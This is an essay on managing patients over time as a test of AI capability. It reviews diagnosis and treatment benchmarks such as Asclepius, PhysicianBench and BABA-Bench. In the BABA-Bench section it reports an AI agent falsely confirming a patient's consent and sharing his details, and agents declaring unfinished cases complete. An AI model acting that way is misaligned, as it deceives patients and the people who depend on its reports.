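# Managing patients over months as a measure of AI capability

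## Diagnosing a patient and managing a patient

Diagnosis means identifying the condition that explains a patient's symptoms and findings. Management is everything that clinicians and patients do about a condition over time: tests, treatment, monitoring, follow-up visits and changes of plan. A doctor who hears crackles in a feverish patient's chest, looks at the X-ray and concludes "pneumonia" has made a diagnosis. Management includes deciding which antibiotic to give, whether the patient can go home, and what to do if the fever is still there in two days.

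Researchers have spent decades on how doctors reach diagnoses and far less time on management reasoning, the thinking by which a clinician chooses among reasonable options for a particular patient and revises the choice later. *Management reasoning beyond the diagnosis* (Cook, Sherbino and Durning, 2018), a two-page commentary in the medical journal JAMA, called for research on management reasoning and listed five ways it differs from diagnostic reasoning, among them that management changes over time and that teams carry it out. *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the use of clinical information (history, examination, test results), people's preferences, medical knowledge and the circumstances of the case to make decisions about treatment, more tests, return visits and the use of scarce resources for one particular patient.

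On this view, a diagnosis matters only insofar as it affects what someone does. In *Management Reasoning*, Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) give the example of an emergency physician who sends a patient home with "noncardiac chest pain" without learning what caused the pain. That decision can be sound even though the diagnosis is vague. An MRI scan for back pain, by contrast, can produce a much more specific diagnosis, but it rarely changes what the doctor does first, so doctors commonly consider it a waste.

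### How the two tasks differ

Most of the comparison below comes from the 2019 article by Cook and colleagues.

| | Diagnosis | Management |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as right | A label that is correct or incorrect | Any of several defensible plans |
| The patient's condition | Fixed at the moment of the question | Changing, partly because of what the clinician does |
| How anyone finds out | An answer key or a definitive test | The patient's outcome, often months or years later |
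| The patient's part | Source of information | Partner whose wishes and means alter the plan |
| What to do when unsure | Use a less specific label | Make a bigger plan, with more monitoring and more contingencies |

A coronary artery is blocked or it is not. Whether to open it, and how, depends on the patient's wishes, on cost, on how much risk the doctor will tolerate, and even on which operation the local surgeons happen to be good at. Cook and colleagues point to a way of writing such decisions down, the threshold approach of Pauker and Kassirer, which combines the probability of disease with the costs and benefits of testing and treating. In its simplest form, leaving tests aside, let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when *p* × *B* exceeds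 (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If a patient puts the benefit of treatment at nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Another patient who dreads the side effects might put the benefit at only three times the harm, which raises the threshold to 25%. If the doctor estimates *p*, the chance of disease, at 15% for both, the first patient should take the treatment and the second should not. The doctor can estimate *p* through diagnosis but has to learn much of *B* and *H* from the patient.

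The formula describes one decision at one moment, but management is a series of decisions. For high blood pressure, a doctor might begin with lifestyle measures, add hydrochlorothiazide (a drug that makes the body shed salt and water) if those fail, and then add lisinopril (which relaxes the blood vessels). Cook and colleagues stress that the later steps are only possibilities when the doctor first thinks of them. A changed diagnosis normally means that the earlier one was wrong or provisional, unless the illness itself has changed, but a doctor can switch drugs in month four without the choice in month one having been a mistake. Treatment also affects what the clinician measures. Once the patient starts on a tablet, the next blood pressure reading reflects the disease, the tablet, and whether the patient has been taking it.

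All this makes management hard to grade. An examiner can write down the answer to a diagnostic case in advance. The nearest equivalent for a management plan is the patient's outcome, which depends partly on luck. *Management Reasoning*, an essay from CLOSLER, a clinical excellence programme at Johns Hopkins, points out that the quality of an outcome does not always match the quality of the decisions behind it. Judging management by outcomes therefore takes many patients as well as a long wait.

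The patient also has a say in management. A student can solve a diagnostic case from the chart alone. But if the patient says that she cannot afford the drug or will not come back in two weeks, the plan changes, even though the diagnosis is still pneumonia. In a 2022 study, Cook and colleagues watched ten staged consultations about hypertension, high cholesterol, fibromyalgia, diabetes and thyroid cancer. One of the least effective was also very fluent. The physician explained why treatment was needed, recommended a single drug, listed its side effects, arranged a follow-up visit and ended the consultation without letting the patient speak.

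Diagnosis and management are harder to separate in practice. Doctors usually do both at the same time, and each informs the other. For example, if a shadow on the lung clears up on antibiotics, the recovery supports the diagnosis of pneumonia. Cook and colleagues also count the decision to order another test as management, even when the test serves only to sharpen a diagnosis. Drawing the line elsewhere would make the two tasks look more alike. The scheme also has little data behind it. The 2018 and 2019 articles are conceptual, and the ten videos, the longest of which is seven minutes, cannot show anyone managing a patient over months. The claim that management is harder than diagnosis rests on the considered judgement of physicians who do both, and nobody in this literature has measured the difference.

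### One diagnosis, more than one right plan

Early prostate cancer is an example. Suppose two healthy men, both 62, each have a small tumour confined to the prostate. Both tumours are in grade group 1, the least aggressive of five. Both men have a level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that tends to rise with prostate disease, of 4.6 nanograms per millilitre. European guidelines class both cancers as low risk. The first man is afraid of incontinence and impotence, and does not mind regular tests. The second cannot bear the thought of an untreated cancer in his body.

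The first man can rightly choose active surveillance, regular testing with curative treatment held in reserve, and the second can rightly have his prostate removed. NICE, the body that writes guidelines for the health service in England, recommends that doctors offer surveillance to men at the lowest risk, and consider surgery or radiotherapy if surveillance is unsuitable or unacceptable to the man, according to the charity Prostate Cancer UK. At the next risk level, doctors should offer a choice between all three. NICE's *Prostate cancer* (2019) tells clinicians to take the guideline into account alongside the patient's needs, preferences and values, and adds that following it is not mandatory.

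Suppose a third man has the same cancer, but also has severe heart disease and probably less than ten years to live. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that for him the European guidelines recommend watchful waiting, in which doctors treat symptoms if they appear but no longer try to cure the cancer.

Much of this latitude is based on ProtecT, a British trial. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,643 men with localised prostate cancer to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy and followed them for a median of 15 years. Prostate cancer killed 17 of the 545 men in the monitoring group (3.1%), 12 of the 553 in the surgery group (2.2%) and 16 of the 545 in the radiotherapy group (2.9%), and these differences could easily be due to chance. The cancer spread in 9.4% of the monitoring group,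 about twice the share in either of the other groups. Donovan, Wade and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, asked the same men about their lives between years 7 and 12. General quality of life was similar across the groups, but urinary leakage, sexual function and faecal leakage varied with the treatment. A man choosing between these options has to weigh a higher chance of spread against a higher chance of, say, needing pads, and the right choice depends on his own priorities, which a trial can't determine.

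ProtecT does not show that monitoring is as good as treatment for everyone. More than a third of the men had intermediate or high-risk disease, and monitoring relied mainly on PSA, without the MRI scans that now guide surveillance. Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues warn against applying the figures to men with confirmed low-risk cancer today. They also cite a cohort of 21,282 men in Ontario with low-grade disease, in which survival from prostate cancer was about one percentage point lower under surveillance than after immediate treatment. These patients were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

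At ten years, the monitoring group in the trial already had more metastases (cancers that had spread), and Hamdy and colleagues expected this to lead to more deaths by year 15, but it did not. Anyone who had judged the three plans at year ten by the best intermediate sign available would have got the ranking on deaths wrong, or at least been too confident in it. Monitoring was also often the first step in a longer sequence. By the end of follow-up, 61% of the men in that group had undergone surgery or radiotherapy, while 24% were alive and had needed no treatment for the cancer. Even though the trial was randomised, 95 of the men assigned to surgery went on to active monitoring instead.

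### Planning, feedback and physical action

A man who chooses surveillance for prostate cancer needs his clinicians to decide in advance how they will respond to each possible test result. In the ProtecT trial, clinicians measured PSA every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that, and they reviewed a patient if his PSA rose by 50% or more within twelve months.

Managing a patient also involves interpreting new test results. A rising PSA may be ordinary variation, a sign of growth, or a sign of a more aggressive tumour that the first biopsy missed. Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues advise doctors to check the scans, earlier samples and pathology, and to take new tissue where needed, before changing the treatment. Stable results do not rule out progression either. According to *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety*, a study of men under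 monitoring in ProtecT, clinicians told the men that the cancer might progress undetected and that they might miss the chance of a cure.

Somebody also has to do the physical work of drawing blood, examining the prostate, taking the biopsy and, if necessary, operating. Patients who had radiotherapy in the ProtecT trial received it in 37 doses, and for each one the patient had to be on the table and the beam correctly aimed.

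Tasks like this can be measured by labour time, the hours of work they take a skilled person, or by elapsed time, the calendar time from start to end, including waiting. On the ProtecT schedule, a man monitored for 15 years has between 18 and 32 PSA tests. Assuming each test and the conversation that follows it take half an hour of skilled work, the labour time over those 15 years is between 9 and 16 hours, excluding biopsies and any treatment. Building a piece of software might also take a programmer 16 hours of labour, but the elapsed time would be only a few days, and every mistake would show up within minutes of being made.

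An AI system could do more or less of this work. A chatbot that only explains one PSA result is giving advice. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as ordering a test, and continues from the results. Engineers call a process a closed loop when the results of each action are measured and determine the next action. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. Prostate surveillance is also a closed loop, but months pass between readings and the patient can overrule a decision.

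One reason to test AI on managing patients is that chatbots have become good at naming conditions from typed symptoms, as Parsons observes in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, so we learn less from another diagnostic quiz than we used to. Another reason, which Knowledge at Wharton attributes to the operations and management researchers Christian Terwiesch, Lennart Meincke and Arnd Huchzermeier, is that care unfolds over time, and a test that scores isolated answers cannot show how a system copes with uncertainty, time pressure and trade-offs. They had emergencies in mind, where a patient can deteriorate while the clinician waits for a result. Over months, more can go wrong, because an early choice limits later ones and the patient may stop cooperating. Managing patients is also relevant to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a scale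 comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Much of the work that such a change would involve, from running a laboratory to putting up a building, also consists of linked decisions whose results come late and partly depend on other people. A system that could manage patients well for a year would be some evidence that AI can do such work, though how much depends on how closely the other jobs resemble medicine.

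## The measured gap between diagnosis and treatment

AI systems have outscored doctors at diagnosing patients in several recent tests. They do noticeably worse when researchers also grade what they do next, such as ordering the right drug for the diagnosis before the patient deteriorates. The evidence for this difference comes from simulators and copies of real health records, and most of it covers hours of care rather than months.

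### Tests of diagnosis

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared o1, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2024, with two senior physicians on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency room. o1 and the physicians listed possible diagnoses from the text of each patient's record at three points: at triage, when staff sort new arrivals by urgency; after the emergency physician had seen the patient; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from o1, and when asked to guess, they mostly said they couldn't tell.

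| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The figures are the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. At triage, o1 met that standard for 51 of the 76 patients, and the physicians for 42 and 38. By admission, when more information was available, o1 was ahead of the better physician by two patients, which could easily be chance. The scoring was also fairly rough, since the two judges gave the same score only 54% of the time. The team's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), has 79 cases and figures for o1 that are one to three points lower, so its numbers should not be mixed with these.

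The rest of the paper covers written cases, separate from the 76 patients. On 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, included the right diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. It also scored far above physicians on five management cases, but these too only required it to answer questions on paper.

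By the time o1 received an emergency case, nurses and doctors had questioned the patient and decided what to write down. Nobody treated a patient based on o1's list of diagnoses. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, said the press release referred to emergency room decisions, but the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues likewise concede that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do right away.

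Microsoft's researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the same journal into a test in which their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has to request information piece by piece. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the case file and releases a finding only when asked. The researchers also counted the cost of the information, so ordering every test raises a system's total. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) credits the Microsoft team with better accuracy at lower cost, but notes that the patient neither improves nor deteriorates, results arrive immediately, and the system can deliberate for as long as it likes before giving a single answer, a diagnosis.

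MIRA, an agent from TUD Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions, comes closer to treating patients. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) gave it a virtual health record and more than 500 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. MIRA can order and interpret tests, prescribe drugs, schedule procedures and admit patients, choosing from more than 85,000 options. It chats with a second AI agent that plays the patient and can reveal only what the real patient's notes contain. MIRA's average diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six physicians, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The researchers measured this accuracy across eight conditions, according to pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making*,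 so it is weak evidence of how well MIRA diagnoses other illnesses.

MIRA also made treatment plans, but the headline figure is for diagnosis. The cases came from old records, so MIRA's prescriptions could not affect what happened to the patients. In all of these accuracy figures, a system that correctly diagnoses pneumonia but does not prescribe an antibiotic still gets full credit.

### The execution gap

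In the Clinical Environment Simulator, a computer model of an emergency department, an AI agent loses points if it forgets a needed antibiotic. The agent runs a six-hour shift with four beds, six nurses and one physician, and twelve patients arrive at staggered times. Their vital signs keep changing, test results come back after a delay, and patients can deteriorate if left too long. The agent orders tests, gives drugs, calls in specialists and decides each patient's disposition, which means whether they go home, to a ward or elsewhere. Afterwards, a language model with the reference course of each case grades the agent from 1 to 5 on its diagnosis, its critical actions (the treatments and other steps the patient most needs), the timeliness of those actions, and the disposition.

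In *Asclepius*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five agents through ten of these shifts, 120 patients in total. Three were commercial systems given only a minimal task description: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Code. The fourth was Claude Code with better tools for working the simulator and a handwritten operating manual. The fifth, Asclepius, is the researchers' extension of the fourth.

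| System | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 |
| Gemini | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 |
| Claude Code | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
| Claude Code with manual | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 |

Yuan and colleagues call this pattern the execution gap. The agent reaches the correct diagnosis but fails to turn it into complete and timely treatment while it has several patients to look after. But deciding whether to admit a patient is also a management decision, and the last column shows that the agents were about as good at it as at diagnosis. So they could usually work out what was wrong with a patient and where the patient should go, but they had trouble with the care in between.

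A 4.39 on one scale and a 2.94 on another are hard to interpret together. The grader might be harsher about critical actions, where there are more things to miss. Scores from the same shifts would show whether physicians also lose more points on treatment than on diagnosis, but the main comparison includes no physician scores. The researchers also made three counts of specific failures, which are easier to interpret.

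The manual tells the agent to treat patients before moving them on. The agent with the manual moved 16% of patients on after one treatment order or none in the first two hours of a shift, and 57% in the last two. Yuan and colleagues attribute this rise to the agent following its instructions less closely as the shift goes on. They argue that the later patients weren't simply harder, because Asclepius had the same patients in the same order and its rate rose only from 10% to 12%. But the agent with the manual might also have cut corners because more patients were waiting.

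Incomplete treatment was also counted. Among patients whom the agent diagnosed correctly, 19% received no treatment for the disease. Others received only part of a drug combination, or a familiar drug instead of the one that guidelines specify.

The evidence for neglect of severe cases is weaker. Severe patients scored 1.13 points lower on timeliness than the others. But Yuan and colleagues defined "severe" patients as the 20 whose encounters the grader rated 2 or less overall when the agent with the manual ran them. If a low rating partly reflects poor handling, the definition itself creates some of the gap, and the gap would shrink on any second run, even if the agent were no better.

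One patient had atrial flutter, in which the upper chambers of the heart beat far too fast. The agent diagnosed it correctly and ordered a blood thinner and fluids, but gave nothing to slow the heart. The simulated patient's pulse rose from 135 to 153, and the blood oxygen level fell from 95% to 86%. When Asclepius treated the same patient, one of its components flagged that a drug to slow the heart and a longer-term plan to prevent clots were missing. The agent ruled out the conditions that would make the heart-slowing drug dangerous, ordered both treatments, and admitted the patient to cardiology in stable condition.

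### What narrowed the gap

Asclepius runs on the same model as the agent with the manual, Claude Opus 4.6. Yuan and colleagues changed the software around the model, often called scaffolding. Between shifts, a separate agent reads the logs and scores, then rewrites the operating manual. During a shift, the main agent can consult a library of drug regimens and doses. It also delegates three recurring decisions to helper agents: whom to see next, what the diagnosis is, and which treatments are still missing. Each helper gets only the information for its own decision.

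Diagnosis scores did not change, while scores rose by 25% for critical actions and 13% for timeliness. The gap between diagnosis and critical-action scores roughly halved, from 1.45 points to 0.71. The share of correctly diagnosed patients who got no treatment for their disease also fell by about half, to 9%.

Those averages include six shifts whose logs were used to write the new manual. On the four shifts that the rewriting agent had no access to, which covered 48 patients, critical actions still improved by 22%, a gain unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.024). Timeliness and the overall score improved less on those four shifts, and these gains could be due to chance. The self-rewriting manual is the most novel part of the system, but on the same shifts it added only 0.02 points to the overall score that the library and the helpers achieved without it. The helpers alone did about as well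 there as the complete system. Each system ran each shift only once, so these results are weak evidence about which component helps most.

Because diagnosis scores stayed flat, Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to better execution rather than better clinical judgement. This seems to overrate the underlying model. The library and some of the edits to the manual contain medical knowledge. One edit corrected the dose of a blood thinner from the amount that prevents clots to the amount that treats them. An agent that gets this dose wrong has made a medical mistake about treatment, which more diligence would not fix.

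The grading has weaknesses too. The main grader, GPT-4.1, belongs to the same family of models as the software that generates the simulated patients, so the two could share errors. Four other language models regraded the patients of the two main systems and found similar gains, so the improvement is unlikely to be an artifact of one grader. But no experts checked the grades on Asclepius's runs, and all five graders could be wrong in the same way about what good treatment looks like.

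### Orders in a health record

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) relies less on grading by a language model. Its 100 tasks are based on real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question and the specialist reads the patient's record and replies with advice. The agent works in a copy of a real record, with details altered for privacy. It has to find the relevant results, decide what to do, place the orders and write the note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. Each task has several checkpoints. A language model grades those that require judgement against a rubric, but for others a program queries the record to check, for example, that it contains a prescription for the right drug at the right dose.

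GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt but only 28% consistently across three attempts. Treatment planning was the hardest type of task. Among the other 11 models, the best score was 23.5% on treatment planning and 43.6% on diagnosis.

An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and there are 670 checkpoints for 100 tasks, or 6.7 each. Suppose an agent passes each checkpoint with probability *q*, independently of the others. Its chance of completing an average task is then:

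*q*^6.7

Setting this equal to 0.463 gives *q* ≈ 0.89, so GPT-5.5's 46% is roughly what we'd expect from an agent that gets nine steps in ten right. Triage required o1 to get only one thing right, so the gap between its 67% and GPT-5.5's 46% doesn't show that treatment is harder. Comparing treatment planning with diagnosis within the benchmark is fairer because both involve several steps, although treatment tasks may have more.

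About half of the agents' failed checkpoints, averaged over the 12 models, were failures of clinical reasoning, and only 19% were failures to carry out an action. The low share of action failures does not rule out an execution gap. When Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more closely, they found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. Typically the agent had the right general plan but left something out, such as a dose, a plan for monitoring or a safety warning. When an action was missing, the most common reason was that the agent had written the correct order in its note but never placed it, so a colleague reading the note would think the patient was on the drug.

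These omissions resemble the ones in the simulated emergency shift, but here the agent had only one patient and no time pressure, so crowding can't be the whole explanation. The patient record in *PhysicianBench* doesn't change in response to treatment, so the task ends without showing whether the ordered drug worked.

### Getting care from insurers and clinics

After a clinician orders a new walker for a patient, for example, someone still has to find out which insurer pays, obtain the prescription and get a supplier to deliver it. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turns 47 real cases of this kind into simulations. A clinician has already recommended the care, so the agent doesn't have to make a diagnosis. It starts with a short brief and a few contacts, and has to find out the rest by questioning insurers, clinics, pharmacies and suppliers. Some don't answer the first time,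 and some are dead ends.

A fixed program, not a language model, decides whether each run succeeded. It checks whether the agent achieved all the outcomes the patient needed and, separately, whether the agent followed the rules: getting permission first, acting only on facts it had confirmed, and avoiding prohibited actions. Claude Opus 5 achieved all the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but passed every check in only 52.5%. Across 14 models, 921 of 1,974 runs achieved all the required outcomes, but the agent broke at least one rule in 254 of those. Most of the permission failures involved the patient's consent.

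In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid programme. Claude Opus 5 asked whether it could contact his primary care office, and he agreed. It then ticked a box on a form to confirm that he had reviewed when this permission would end and how to withdraw it, though it had discussed neither with him. Later it booked him an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and said he had consented. All sixteen runs that reached every outcome in this case, by various models, included the same false confirmation.

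When every successful run breaks the same rule, the models may share a blind spot, or busy humans may break it too. Vasudevan and colleagues have no human baseline, so we can't tell which. But they chose the cases' rules with experienced patient advocates, and most of us would object if a doctor's office made up our consent. An evaluation that checked only whether the scooter arrived would have missed the problem.

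In the paper's most useful experiment, which examined why models fail, Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route through each case that the researchers had already verified to be safe and sufficient. With the route, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed all checks in 91.5% of its runs, up from 29.8%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 97.2%, up from 44.0%. The main difficulty for these models was therefore finding a long plan, since they could carry one out quite reliably once they had it.

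This makes "execution gap" a slightly misleading name. In the atrial flutter case, too, the agent ordered the missing drugs as soon as a helper had listed them. Much of what looks like poor execution seems to come from incomplete plans. The drift over a shift is harder to explain this way, because the same agent followed the treatment rule far more often in the first two hours. We can also learn only so much about managing an illness from a verified route. Someone who knows the system can write down all the steps for a walker in advance, but with high blood pressure, the second step depends on how the first one affected the patient.

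### Where the gap does not appear

The study by Meincke and colleagues at Wharton is the best evidence against a general gap. They connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a simulator that medical schools use for training, and ran it 60 times on each of four cases: low blood sugar at home, and pneumonia, stroke and heart failure in an emergency room. The virtual patient's condition changes while the model is generating a response. They compared these runs with 14,691 runs from student accounts and one run per case by an emergency physician.

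In the low blood sugar case, the model was marginally better at treating than at diagnosing. It stabilised the patient in all 60 runs and picked the right diagnosis in 97% of them. Students succeeded in 95% of their runs and took 285 seconds on average, against 177 for the model. One run included a very short closed loop, in which the model gave the patient a sugary drink, measured her blood sugar again, and added glucose gel when the level rose only slowly. On the harder cases, the model matched or beat the students' completion rates but talked to the patient less than the students or the physician did.

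The low blood sugar case is easy because the user only has to give sugar and call an ambulance. The pneumonia case is harder because the patient needs antibiotics, a drug for the fever, oxygen and fluids, and students ran out of time in 21% of their attempts. An agent with a serious inability to act on a diagnosis should have struggled there. However, the model had only one patient to treat, compared with twelve in the emergency shift. It also chose treatments from menus, which may have reminded it of things it would otherwise have left out. The choice of simulator clearly makes a large difference, because a more recent version of Gemini had the lowest scores of any agent in the emergency shift.

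The students are also a modest standard. Meincke and colleagues could not verify who was using the accounts, and a single run by one physician isn't enough to judge how good physicians are. The study shows that a model from 2025 could diagnose and treat one acutely ill virtual patient about as well as people in training.

### Newer models and longer care

Most of these results are for models that their makers have since replaced. o1 dates from 2024. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* noted that MIRA and Google's AMIE, which Google tested on simulated patients over several visits, ran on models already out of date when the studies appeared in June 2026. The emergency-shift results for Claude Code and Asclepius are for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and the *Asclepius* paper has no results for either. *BABA-Bench*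 is the most current of the tests, and its models include Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

Progress between versions is uneven. On *PhysicianBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 27.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5, released a month later, completed 46.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 looked up more of the record than Opus 4.6 and left out fewer required items. Such omissions account for much of the execution gap, so a current model might show a smaller gap in the emergency shift, but this is a guess until somebody tests one.

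The step from hours to months is a bigger unknown. The emergency shift lasts six simulated hours and a BodyInteract case at most 20 minutes, while in *PhysicianBench* no time passes. *BABA-Bench* has delays and deadlines, but waiting is little burden for the agent, because it can skip ahead with a "wait" command and the software gives it an updated file of everything it has found out so far after every action. When Vasudevan and colleagues removed the delays, deadlines and dead ends, the two models they tested passed somewhat less often.

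Slower care could make some of these failures less common. A doctor who sees a patient every three months also has many other patients, but they do not all deteriorate at once, and the doctor has time to go through a checklist before each visit. The doctor may also notice a forgotten prescription at the next appointment, if the patient returns.

Agents that stop too early are a greater worry in care that lasts months than in emergency care. In *BABA-Bench*, 71% of the incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work unfinished, and about a fifth reached the action limit. Of the 717 final reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 were wrong. In an emergency department, a nurse would probably notice an untreated patient within the hour. If an agent closes the case of a patient with high blood pressure after the first prescription, the patient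 may feel well for years, so nobody has a reason to check.

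## Planning treatment over months

As in prostate surveillance, a doctor who starts a patient on a low dose of a heart drug doesn't yet know what the dose will be in three months, but can plan how each test result would change it. For example, the doctor might double the dose if the patient's blood pressure stays high enough and halve it if her potassium rises too high. A policy is a rule of this kind, which gives an action for every situation that may arise.

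A policy that adjusts treatment as the patient responds can be better than any single fixed dose. Suppose a drug gives 10 points of benefit to a patient who tolerates the full dose and 6 points to anyone on a low dose. Of every ten patients, seven tolerate the full dose and three collapse on it and lose 10 points, and nobody can tell in advance which patients will collapse. Giving everyone the full dose is then worth 4 points on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10), so the low dose, at 6, is the best single answer. But a doctor who starts everyone on the low dose, checks after two weeks how they are coping, and raises the dose only for the seven who can take it gets an average of 8.8 points (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6). If the doctor misjudges one patient in five at that check, the average is still 7.3. An examiner who asks only which dose to prescribe would mark the low dose as correct, and would not find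 out whether the candidate knew to check on the patient later and raise the dose if appropriate.

### The decision problem

Mathematicians write this sort of problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has five parts.

| Part | Symbol | For a patient with heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | *s*ₜ | How well her heart pumps, how much her kidneys can take |
| Observation | *o*ₜ | Blood pressure, pulse, potassium, what she reports |
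| Action | *a*ₜ | Raise, lower or stop a drug, order a test, or wait |
| Transition | *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ given *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ) | How likely each new state is after that action |
| Outcome | *r*ₜ | Months at home count in favour, hospital stays and death against |

"Partially observable" means that the clinician never sees the state itself, only signs of it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so anything from the past that still matters, such as an old reaction to a drug, has to be part of the state. By visit *t* the clinician knows the history:

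*h*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ)

A policy π turns that history into the next action, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ). The best policy has the highest expected total, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + …, over all the visits. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical encounter in these terms because the illness is hidden, questions and tests reveal information gradually, and the outcome depends on the whole sequence of decisions.

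In principle, a planner can work backwards from the last visit to the first, finding the best action at each visit for every possible history. This can show that a drug that does slightly less this month is the right choice because it leaves better options for next month. In practice, there are too many histories. Three possible results at each of six visits already give 3⁶ = 729. Doctors cope by using rules that ignore most of the history, such as halving the dose whenever potassium is above a certain level.

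Medical statisticians have their own version, the dynamic treatment regime, which Susan Murphy set out in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2003). It is a list of rules, *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₖ, one for each stage of treatment. Each rule determines the next treatment from the patient's history up to that stage. The rules use only what the clinic has recorded, so nobody has to model the hidden state. Researchers can test the rules in a trial by randomising the same patients more than once. For example, they might randomly assign patients who don't respond to the first drug to a higher dose or a second drug. They can also randomise patients once, between two complete regimes, or try to learn a regime from past records.

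### Four drugs in three months

In heart failure the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. For patients whose main pumping chamber empties poorly, the European Society of Cardiology's 2021 guideline recommends four classes of drug. An ACE inhibitor such as ramipril relaxes the blood vessels. A beta blocker such as bisoprolol slows the heart. Spironolactone blocks a hormone that makes the body hold on to salt, and dapagliflozin makes the kidneys pass more sugar and water into the urine. Dapagliflozin has one dose, but the other three need titration, which means raising or lowering the dose in steps and checking the patient's response before each step.

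Take a woman of 64 who has just left hospital. Her blood pressure is 124/76, her pulse 84, and her potassium 4.4 millimoles per litre. Her kidneys filter 62 millilitres of blood a minute, somewhat below normal. One reasonable schedule, with the guideline's starting and target doses, is this:

| Week | If the checks allow it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start ramipril 2.5 mg twice a day, bisoprolol 1.25 mg and dapagliflozin 10 mg |
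| 2 | Add spironolactone 25 mg; raise bisoprolol to 2.5 mg |
| 3 | Blood test only |
| 4 | Raise ramipril to 5 mg twice a day (target) |
| 6 | Raise bisoprolol to 5 mg |
| 8 | Raise spironolactone to 50 mg (target) |
| 9 | Blood test only |
| 10 | Raise bisoprolol to 10 mg (target) |
| 12 | Review everything |

Before each step the doctor checks her blood pressure, pulse, potassium and kidney function. Ramipril and spironolactone both raise potassium, so changing them in different weeks makes it easier to tell which one caused a problem. The order is debatable, though, and some cardiologists would start all four drugs within days. The plan includes two extra blood tests because the guideline calls for a test one week after starting or increasing spironolactone.

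The schedule is the path she follows if everything goes well. The rest of the policy is in the branches, for which the guideline's practical advice gives thresholds:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Potassium above 5.5 | Halve spironolactone; above 6.0, stop it |
| Kidney filtration below 30 | Halve spironolactone; below 20, stop it |
| Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, up by less than half | Carry on with ramipril |
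| Creatinine doubled | Stop ramipril and ask a specialist |
| Low blood pressure, no symptoms | Usually no change |
| Pulse below 50 and symptoms getting worse | Halve bisoprolol |

Suppose her potassium in week 3 is 5.7. The advice on spironolactone is to halve the dose, and the advice on ACE inhibitors is to stop them above 5.5 and call a specialist. Doing both would remove much of her treatment because of one blood test. The doctor would probably ask about salt substitutes, which often contain potassium, and repeat the test, since damaged blood cells in the tube can raise the reading. If the second result is also high, the doctor has to decide which drug the patient can better do without, because the rules for single drugs don't cover that choice.

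The delay also pushes back every later step. By week 12 she might be taking the full dose of ramipril, half the target dose of spironolactone and 5 mg of bisoprolol, and the plan would still have worked as intended.

### How well doctors do it

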